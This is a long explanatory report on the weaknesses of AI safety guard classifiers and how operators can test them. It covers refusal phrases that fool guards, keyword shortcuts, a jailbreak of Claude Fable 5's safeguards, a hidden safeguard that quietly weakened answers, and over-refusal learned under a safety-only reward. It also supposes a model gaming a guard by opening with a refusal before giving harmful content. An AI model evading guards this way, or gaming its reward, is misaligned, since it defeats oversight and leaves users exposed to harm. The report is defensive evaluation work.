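| Qwen3Guard (8B) | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
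| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (8B) | Aegis 2.0 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning (4B) | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The control text matters because any added sentence can change a borderline verdict. WildGuard shows a 37-point gap between refusal text and control text, so the refusal itself is almost certainly responsible. For the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the gap is only about 2 points, so most of their failures in this test may come from a general sensitivity to added text.

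Other settings gave higher rates. Feng and colleagues also used the Aegis 2.0 test set and varied where the phrase appeared. WildGuard's worst result was 59%, and the larger Llama Guard 3 reached 24%. But the paper reports control results only for the main setting, so it isn't clear how much of that 24% is due to the refusal.

The detection failure rate can make a guard look more reliable than it is. It covers only three phrases, and the smaller GuardReasoner's rate rose from 21.7% to 28.1% with six. The rate also can't exceed the guard's original recall, so a guard that catches nothing gets a perfect 0%, which is why the rate is best read alongside recall.

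WildGuard seems to respond more to the meaning of a refusal than to particular words. In tests of one refusal phrase, the failure rate was zero with a fragment that expressed no refusal, 5% with a partial refusal, and 21% with the complete phrase.

Five of the guards also classify whether a response is a refusal, which makes it possible to check whether a guard that misjudges harm also mistakes the response for a refusal. Both mistakes occurred together in 62% of WildGuard's failures but only 19% of those of the larger Qwen3Guard. In the remaining failures, the harm verdict changed but the refusal verdict didn't. An operator who looks only for responses that the guard newly marks as refusals will therefore miss these failures.

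### How strong is the link to training data?

The results are consistent with the audit. The three guards trained on the two uneven datasets have high failure rates, while the two trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it stay close to their control rates. Aegis 2.0 includes the varied safe responses that Ghosh and colleagues added.

This is a correlation across a few guards, which also differ in base model, size and training method. Feng and colleagues couldn't audit the training data for Llama Guard 3 or Qwen3Guard because the models' makers haven't published it.

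It is also not obvious why the Aegis 2.0 additions would work. They are all safe responses, so they don't supply the missing harmful refusals. They may help by training the guard on many safe answers that lack standard refusal wording, which makes that wording a less useful sign of safety. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one base model on different versions of the same dataset, one with added harmful refusals and another with more varied safe responses.

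Benchmarks also don't measure how much harm the shortcut does in practice. Feng and colleagues inserted the phrases themselves, and nobody knows how often main models combine a refusal with harmful content in live traffic. If that is rare, ordinary users would seldom trigger the failure, but an attacker could still look for ways to trigger it.

### Switching off the shortcut

One way to fix a guard is to retrain it on better data, which must first be collected. Feng and colleagues instead tried to find the parts of each guard responsible for the shortcut and switch them off. They worked with attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, each of which computes one of the many intermediate values a layer produces for each token.

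The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the guard on harmful training responses with and without the refusal phrases, and collect up to 300 cases in which a phrase changes the verdict to harmless. Add 150 ordinary responses, half of them refusals, as examples of behavior to keep.
2. Freeze the guard's weights and attach an on-off switch to every attention head and neuron.
3. Use an optimizer to sort these parts into two groups. With only the first group switched on, the guard should give its usual verdicts on the ordinary responses. With only the second group on, it should reproduce the mistaken verdicts.
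4. Penalize the size of the second group, so that it contains as few parts as possible.
5. Permanently set the weights of the second group to zero.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to minimizing one total:

$$\text{loss} = 10\,L_{\text{usual}} + L_{\text{mistaken}} + 10\,L_{\text{size}}$$

The first term is the first group's error on the ordinary responses, the second is the second group's error in reproducing the mistakes, and the third grows with the size of the second group. The heavy weight on the first term makes the optimizer less likely to remove parts that the guard needs for normal work.

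Feng and colleagues used different examples for GuardReasoner because it writes out its reasoning. Comparing its output with and without a phrase would have mixed the shortcut's effect with other differences in the text, so they compared two phrases on the same response, one that fooled the guard and one that didn't.

The optimization takes a few hours on one graphics processor, and the repaired guard runs no slower than the original. Feng and colleagues repaired seven guards, leaving out the two that barely needed it. The second group contained between 0.7% and 8.6% of the parts. The mean detection failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44% on WildGuardTest and from 17.0% to 4.0% on BeaverTails, a test set not used in the repair. The repair also mostly worked when the phrases appeared in different places from those used to find the faulty parts.

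The repaired guards could still recognize real refusals. Among the five that report refusals, the average F1 for this task fell only from 87.1 to 86.6, so the guards evidently don't need the shortcut to detect them.

Feng and colleagues report that performance on unmodified responses was broadly preserved, since mean F1 on WildGuardTest fell by only 0.3 points. But mean recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, and when recall rises while F1 stays level, false alarms must have increased. The number of false alarms follows from each guard's published F1 and recall:

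| Guard | DFR before | DFR after | False alarms before, of 1,406 harmless responses | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 37.7% | 2.9% | 29 | 47 |
| GuardReasoner (1B) | 21.7% | 11.7% | 42 | 70 |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 16.0% | 8.5% | 42 | 44 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 18.1% | 0.4% | 79 | 168 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 6.4% | 0.4% | 37 | 90 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 8.9% | 0.4% | 68 | 75 |
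| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 6.0% | 0.0% | 69 | 72 |

False alarms more than doubled for both versions of Llama Guard 3. Part of their improvement may therefore come from flagging more text of every kind, which an operator could also achieve by lowering the threshold for flagging. That can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Qwen3Guard's failures disappeared with only three extra false alarms. Operators who try this repair should measure false alarms separately.

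Which parts are removed also matters. When Feng and colleagues limited the method to removing attention heads from WildGuard, the failure rate stayed at 16%. Limiting it to neurons reduced the failure rate to zero but also cut recall on unmodified responses from 67% to 30%. Removing some of both gave the best result.

This repair is available only to someone who has the guard's weights and already knows which shortcut to look for. It doesn't reveal others.

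### Words that look harmful or safe

Guards also learn shortcuts from the wording of prompts. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha et al., 2025) notes that safe prompts in WildGuard's training data tend to be questions, while harmful ones tend to be instructions. This may be why WildGuard flagged a harmless instruction to create a social media campaign about obesity.

To find the words most closely tied to each label, they used a measure called local mutual information:

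$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Here *w* is a word, *y* is a label, *p*(*w*, *y*) is how often they occur together, and the fraction is the label's frequency among prompts containing the word divided by its overall frequency. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are safe. A word that appears in 100 prompts, 90 of them safe, scores 0.09 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.053. A word that appears in only 10, all safe, scores 0.007. The measure favors common words, which a guard has the most opportunity to learn.

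Tasawong and colleagues then tested both kinds of error. To test for false alarms, they strung together random words typical of harmful prompts. These strings were meaningless, so the guard should have passed them, but WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally flagged more of them as the number of words grew. To test for misses, they used 683 harmful prompts that also contained unrelated words typical of safe prompts. NemoGuard's misses rose from about 40 to 135, and WildGuard's from about 5 to 20.

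WildGuard resisted misleading vocabulary in harmful prompts fairly well, although it had the worst result in the refusal study. The first test covers prompt classification and the second covers response classification, and resisting one kind of shortcut is weak evidence that a model will resist another.

Realistic prompts cause the same kind of false alarm. Lek and colleagues tested guards on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words often found in attempts to manipulate a model. Granite Guardian flagged 2% of prompts with one such word, 5% with two and 11% with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 4%, while ShieldGemma flagged none. Each group had only about 113 prompts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Zaratiana and colleagues checked GLiGuard's false alarms by hand and found that many were reactions to surface wording. In other cases, they thought the flag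 was defensible and the benchmark's label was doubtful.

One might hope to subtract the influence of keywords from the guard's score. Tasawong and colleagues tried this by shuffling the words of each prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary. They ran WildGuard on the shuffled version and subtracted part of that score from the original:

$$f_{\text{adjusted}}(X) = f(X) - \alpha\,\lambda\,f(X_{\text{shuffled}})$$

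The factor λ depends on how many of the prompt's words are typical of the label in question, and α sets the strength of the correction. These are the averages over six test sets:

| Correction, at full strength | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| For words typical of harmful prompts | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| For words typical of safe prompts | 95.0% | 65.1% |

Each correction fixed one kind of error and increased the other. A prompt full of violent words is more likely than average to be harmful, so a guard that stops using keywords will misjudge some prompts it used to get right. The guard needs to learn a better signal to replace them, and training pairs that share vocabulary but differ in intent, like HaloGuard's twins, are meant to teach it one.

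Probes that read a main model's activations can also have this problem, even though activations can represent more than words. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes on several language models and found that their AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after telltale words were removed. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Below 0.10, the probes ranked harmless prompts above harmful ones more than 90% of the time, so the edit misled them rather than just removing evidence. In a small pilot study, training on paired prompts with the same vocabulary made probes more robust.

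### Judging the response by its prompt

Some guards use the prompt as a shortcut when they classify a response, as an early version of HaloGuard 2.0 did.

Lek and colleagues measured this with 250 safe responses. They paired each response once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one, then had each guard classify the response. The table shows how much more often each guard labeled the response unsafe when the prompt was unsafe.

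| Guard | Increase in unsafe verdicts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 42 points |
| WildGuard | 31 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21 points |
| Granite Guardian | 14 points |
| Llama Guard 4 | 13 points |
| LLaDA-Guard | 6 points |
| NemoGuard | 0.4 points |
| ShieldGemma | 0 points |

A guard sometimes needs the prompt to classify a response correctly, but these responses were labelled safe in both cases, so a rise of 42 points is mostly error. In a product, this error would make the guard block good answers to bad questions, such as an explanation of why a plan is dangerous. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found the same effect and also attributed it to shortcut reasoning.

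NemoGuard and ShieldGemma use separate input formats for judging prompts and responses, and Lek and colleagues credit this separation for the two models' near-zero results. A guard's input format may therefore prevent a shortcut that its training data would otherwise encourage.

Lek and colleagues argue that guard models make systematic mistakes partly because the usual training objective rewards only the verdict word. When they made LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict directly instead of scoring every word, its average F1 on five test sets was 4 points lower. That comparison somewhat favors their method because they had trained the model for the word-by-word task.

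### Does reasoning remove shortcuts?

A guard that writes out its reasoning can still fail to detect that a response declines a request and then fulfills it, though the reasoning could in principle help. GuardReasoner reasons before every verdict, but its failure rates in the refusal study were 21.7% and 16.0%, and it had the highest rates of any guard after the repair. The Nemotron reasoning guard had a rate of 4.9%. Since both guards reason, the difference more likely comes from their training data or base models.

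Reasoning may not help guards more because of how developers teach it. *Safety Through Reasoning* trained its guards on explanations of why each conversation's label was correct, written by a larger model that received both the conversation and the label. A guard trained this way learns to justify verdicts, so if it first leans toward "safe" because of a refusal, it may just write a plausible case for "safe".

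*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) offers evidence for this. Generating the guard's reasoning again changed the verdict on only 5% of inputs, and changes were also rare in Na's test of a guard for text and images. Reasoning that reliably reached the right answer would also give stable verdicts, so Na trained a probe to read the verdict from the guard's activations. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the guard wrote most of the explanation.

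Studies disagree about whether reasoning improves accuracy. Na trained the same 1-billion-parameter model with and without reasoning and got average F1 scores of 81.35 and 81.42, respectively. *Safety Through Reasoning* used an 8-billion-parameter model and found that reasoning raised scores slightly on ordinary safety tests, from 83.2 to 84.1, and more on custom policies, from 84.5 to 87.8. Neither study measured shortcuts directly.

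### Does a larger guard help?

Size helps within a family. Feng and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of three guards in six settings each, and the smaller version had the higher failure rate in 16 of the 18 comparisons. These are the averages over the six settings:

| Guard | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner (1B and 8B) | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B and 8B) | 18.7% | 11.3% |
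| Qwen3Guard (0.6B and 8B) | 10.8% | 3.8% |

Size is a poor predictor of how well guards from different families perform. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, did far worse than the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The larger GuardReasoner also did worse on average than the smaller Qwen3Guard. Using a larger version of the same guard will probably reduce these failures, but choosing a different guard can matter more.

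Older research on general language models gives further reason not to rely on size. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested how 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier, judged which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses were identical except that one included an apology, so the correct answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic version. Llama 3 preferred it more strongly with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, but the smaller model showed the stronger preference in a more realistic test that compared responses from different models.

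The larger models agreed with human judges more often, but agreement didn't predict resistance to misleading wording. If most safe responses in the human-labelled data contain an apology, a model can agree with people by detecting apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took a majority vote of three models with opposite biases. This reduced the effect of misleading wording considerably, but even the best combination still favored apologetic responses.

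## What happens when a deployed guard fails?

Operators who rely on a guard may release a model they would otherwise restrict, or give people access they would otherwise refuse. If the guard then fails, those decisions stay in force without the protection that justified them, so the failure is a safety problem even if nobody exploits it.

A company's decision to release a model to the public can depend on its guards. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 has classifiers that block dangerous requests, and Anthropic made it available to the public. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards.

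### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the US Treasury secretary about it, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem, and the agency said it believed someone could remove the model's guardrails.

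On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. The controls covered every location outside the US and every foreign person inside it, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* adds that they also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

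The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it broke through the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He argued that a bypass letting someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Administration officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying the bypass gave access to all of the more advanced model's cyber capabilities.

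Anthropic called the bypass narrow. By its account, Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. When the company tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin of probably harmless requests.

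Anthropic's comparison is the most specific evidence either side has published, and it suggests that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker little new. It doesn't show what someone who kept trying might have produced with the same method, which is closer to what worried the government. The claim about "full" cyber abilities comes from unnamed officials and conflicts with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

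The suspension is a poor measure of the bypass's severity, because the government had other complaints. Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic says the White House didn't raise this in their conversations about the bypass. In July, Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the decision rested on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P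 Global (2026).

Anthropic responded by training a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to a letter seen by Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman).

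A 99% block rate is less reassuring when someone can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a hundred blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days partly to look for such patterns. The 99% rate also covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it is little evidence of how well the guard would block a new one.

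The failure mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with it. Anthropic put Fable 5's deployment at hundreds of millions of people, and for almost three weeks none of them could use it, whether for a security audit or a wedding speech. Companies that had built their products on Fable 5 lost their main model because of a dispute over a guard they didn't run and couldn't inspect.

### Harmless requests that guards blocked

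False alarms can also weaken protection. People who can't get their work done look for a model with looser filters, and operators who receive enough complaints may loosen the guard.

Complaints about Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 show the first effect. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes over 30 reports that month on the GitHub page for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users said the classifier had flagged ordinary software discussions, computational work on the structure of biological molecules, and cybersecurity course materials. One reported that Claude refused to process prompts in Russian. In another case, the system failed to recognize an exemption Anthropic had already approved for cybersecurity work.

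Thirty complaints can't establish a false-alarm rate, since nobody knows how many requests went through without trouble, and people rarely report a filter that works. The failed exemption is a different problem from an overcautious score, because Anthropic had already decided that this customer could do the work and the guard still blocked it.

Some users blocked by a guard could easily switch to another model. In *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a reply explains that the errors came from Anthropic's moderation and that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than Opus 4.6. It suggests alternatives such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is sensible advice for a programmer with a deadline, but it means that a stricter guard can move users to models where that guard has no effect.

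Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) on launch day that Fable 5's safeguards might block some benign requests at first. Early data showed that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so up to 5%, or 50,000 in every million, switched to the less capable Opus 4.8 at least once. Some of those switches were correct, and the figure counts sessions, which may contain many requests.

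Many of the mistakes involved biology, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. People asking about a lab result or a symptom and students learning basic biology got answers from the weaker model.

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It had rewritten the underlying rules to describe in detail which harmless uses are allowed, asked experts to comment on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology-related switches fell by about 85%. If the new version still catches harmful and dual-use research, as the company says, then most of the old version's biology flags were on requests that Anthropic now lets Fable 5 answer, and an operator who treated those flags as evidence of dangerous intent over the previous two months would usually have been wrong.

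Attackers can also cause false alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made image-reading guards reject harmless pictures, with a success rate of up to 84%.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Users can complain about a false alarm only if they know it happened, but Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that gave them no sign of it.

The safeguard covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but its help was deliberately less effective and users were not told. They were told when it handed a cybersecurity or biology request to another model. Anthropic disclosed the AI development safeguard in the model's system card, a 319-page document of safety information. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post by an AI researcher, points out that the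 launch announcement listed the other safeguards but not this one.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. It justified the safeguard by saying that its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that it didn't want to speed up developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards.

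The reaction was quick and mostly hostile. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". By the day after the launch, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible.

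Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation of the tradeoff between visible and hidden classifiers. Attackers can learn from visible blocks, so a visible classifier has to block a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones, than a hidden classifier does. Anthropic said that it chose the hidden version because it could ship quickly with very few false positives, and that this was the wrong choice.

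A silent safeguard can cause problems even when its false-alarm rate is low. At 0.03%, it would affect about 300 requests in a million, but every researcher who got a poor answer about machine learning now had to wonder whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or the safeguard had weakened the answer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that its author's friends who worked on AI safety couldn't tell whether their own research would trigger the safeguard, so they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5. The post also argues that users' complaints had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise. Users can't report a block they can't see, so the company would lose that source of corrections. Outsiders would also struggle to notice if the safeguard's scope grew.

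The visible version sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user each time. Anthropic warned that this would mean more false positives while it refined the classifier. A commenter on the post described a false positive in which Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 during a check of possibly incorrect mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The commenter said the work was of high quality and that they would not have noticed the switch without being told.

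### A guard that wasn't running

A guard can have excellent test scores and still fail because some traffic never reaches it. Anthropic disclosed such a case in its Risk Report of August 14, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details.

In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of them able to hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but the Risk Report acknowledges that the checks at many vendors couldn't have stopped someone seeking chemical or biological weapons.

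The cause was a software setting intended for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the system sent nothing to reviewers. This combination explains how the gap could last eleven months. If only blocking had stopped, someone might have noticed flags with no matching blocks. With logging off too, the platforms' records looked the same as if no user had ever asked about anything dangerous.

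After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

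Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

Reading the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged shows how many flags were mistaken, but it can't show what the model missed, so the review is weaker evidence about the unflagged transcripts. Reading a random sample of those would hardly help, because misuse of this kind is so rare. If staff had read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 133,000 exchanges. The review also can't block an answer that someone received months earlier.

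The gap had already affected a decision about risk. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the feedback platforms. Anthropic has now raised that rating to low. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. That seems right, since nothing in the guard's own output had pointed to this one.

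A second incident involved the same group of workers. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic had restricted the model's release because of its capabilities, but the classifiers weren't there as a backup when that restriction failed. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

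Anthropic didn't have to publish any of this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, thezvi (2026) says he would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would disclose them all. Other developers may have similar gaps, so Anthropic's disclosure is only weak evidence that its safeguards are worse than theirs.

### Flags that led to no adequate action

A guard can also detect a problem without anyone acting on the verdict. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, allege in a lawsuit against OpenAI that this happened before he died by suicide on April 11, 2025. They filed the suit that August. The account below includes their allegations, which OpenAI disputes.

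The complaint says that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's conversations with ChatGPT in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content (Tech Policy Press; Fortune, 2025). Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%, according to Tech Policy Press's quotation of the complaint. PPC Land reports that, according to the complaint, no safety mechanism ended the conversations or directed Adam to human help. The family's lawyers say in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline.

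If the counts are right, a different threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. Even a 90% threshold, which would discard 354 of the 377 flags, leaves 23 messages from one teenager, and the product still needs a way to respond to them. One high score could come from a school essay or a song lyric, so 23 from the same account are much stronger evidence. But a system that scores each message separately can't use that pattern unless someone builds a rule for it.

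The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had the technology to stop dangerous conversations and flag messages for human review, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The company allegedly used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm.

In October 2025 the family amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed ChatGPT's rules, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *Time*. The amended complaint says ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI allegedly told the model to stay in the conversation and give users space to feel heard. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The family says Adam's use rose after this change, reaching more than 300 chats a day by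 April, up from a few dozen a day in January.

Such a change can reasonably be defended, because a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis feeling rejected. But when the main model continues the conversation, the other safeguards become more important, because one of them has to detect when the conversation is getting worse and bring in a human. The complaint alleges that no safeguard did this.

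OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's statement that a full reading of the chat history supports this. Both sides' counts could be accurate, because a main model can recommend a helpline a hundred times while the guard's flags lead to no further action.

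*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes OpenAI's admission that its detection also has gaps, where "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". It reports that OpenAI doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. An operator that decides to act on a flag must still choose an action that doesn't make things worse, as when a child discloses abuse.

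The courts may take years to settle these claims. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) concerns a request to coordinate the Raine case with other suits over ChatGPT. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July 2026 and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' leadership team in August.

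### How errors spread when developers reuse verdicts

In live use, a wrong verdict affects one message. Developers also use classifiers' verdicts to choose training data, reward a main model during training, and score safety tests. A systematic error in these uses can change how a model behaves with every user or what its developer believes about it.

When a guard filters training data, the model can't learn from the text the guard wrongly removes. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues used Perspective API, the comment-scoring tool that preceded today's guards, to remove toxic text from a language model's training data. The resulting model wrote less toxic text by automatic measures, but it became worse at handling text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. A user of such a model would get poorer answers without seeing a blocked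 message or a flag.

The effect could be large if the guard makes many mistakes in some languages. Suppose a developer used the smaller HaloGuard model to filter a collection of harmless documents, 95% English and 5% Hindi, and the model raised false alarms as often as it did on test prompts (4.3% in English, 68.5% in Indian and Nepali languages). The filter would keep about 91 of every 95 English documents but fewer than 2 of every 5 Hindi ones, so Hindi's share would fall from 5% to 1.7%. Web pages differ from test prompts, so the real figure could be quite different.

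Using a guard's verdicts as a reward creates another problem, because training pushes the main model toward whatever the guard accepts. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team rewarded a small model with Qwen3Guard's verdicts. When the safety verdict was the only reward, the model learned to refuse far too much. A guard for harmful content passes nearly every refusal, so refusing is the easiest way to get the reward. The team got better results by also rewarding helpfulness and penalizing unnecessary refusals.

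A guard's shortcuts could also teach a main model behavior that is worse than excessive refusal and harder to notice. If the guard labels responses as safe because they contain refusal wording, the model could earn the reward throughout training by opening with a refusal and then giving the harmful answer.

Safety test scores depend on which guard is used. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of the responses about fraud and scams, while ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of the same responses. A developer who used only ShieldGemma would conclude that the models almost never help with fraud, while one who used WildGuard would see a serious problem.

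Errors also distort comparisons between models, even when every model faces the same guard. If *h* is the true share of harmful responses, *r* is the guard's recall and *f* is its false-alarm rate, the share that the guard reports is

$$\text{reported share} = h\,r + (1-h)\,f$$

WildGuard's results in the refusal study give realistic values: a false-alarm rate of about 2.1%, and a recall of 67.4%, or about 30% with refusal phrases added. The table applies these rates to three imaginary main models:

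| Main model | Truly harmful responses | Share the guard reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5.3% |
| B, a much safer model | 1% | 2.7% |
| C, as harmful as A, but opens each harmful response with a refusal phrase | 5% | 3.4% |

B is five times safer than A, but its reported share is still about half of A's because most of what the guard flags in B's responses is harmless. C's reported share is about a third lower than A's, although C does as much harm. If a developer trained A with this guard as the reward, got C, and then tested C with the same guard, they would record an improvement.

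## How can an operator make a guard dependable and check that it is?

Public test scores are a poor predictor of how well a guard will work in a particular product, so the operator has to test it there before release and keep testing it afterwards. Most of this work requires labelled examples, people who can decide on the right verdict, and a period in which the guard scores messages without blocking any. It doesn't require access to the guard's weights.

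### A release test

The operator of the children's tutoring app starts by writing its policy, which forbids telling a user how much medicine to take. Two people then use the policy to label the same hundred or so messages independently. Where they disagree, the rule is probably unclear. If they disagreed about a question on cough sweets, for example, the operator would state in the definition of medicine whether these count. The operator then keeps the policy fixed, because changing it would change the correct labels.

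The operator next collects fresh examples from the product's own traffic, which the guard's maker is unlikely to have used in training. A random sample is good for measuring false alarms but bad for measuring misses. If one message in a thousand is harmful, someone has to read about 300,000 messages to find 300 harmful ones. The operator therefore has to find harmful examples through user reports, keyword searches or a second guard from another maker, or have staff write them. Each of these methods is biased (a second guard mostly finds examples that are easy for guards to detect), so it helps to record how each example was obtained and compare recall across the methods. The operator can use half of the examples to adjust the guard but should keep the other half unused until the final test.

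The third step uses matched pairs of messages that share a topic and most of their wording but differ in harmfulness. For example, the tutor's policy forbids answering "How many of these tablets can I take?" but allows answering "How many of these tablets come in a box?" A pair counts as correct only if both verdicts are right. A guard that classifies by topic alone gives both messages the same verdict, so it scores 50% on single messages and 0% on pairs. For responses, the operator can pair a safe and a harmful answer to the same prompt and repeat the refusal test from Feng and colleagues, including its control sentences.

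Training on paired examples can also reduce a guard's bias. OpenAI found that an earlier version of its moderation model tended to label certain sentence patterns hateful. To correct this, OpenAI generated sentences that called someone or something selfish or foolish, whose subject was either a group of people (hateful) or an object such as a blanket (safe). Adding 69,000 of these examples to the training data reduced the bias somewhat and raised the area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

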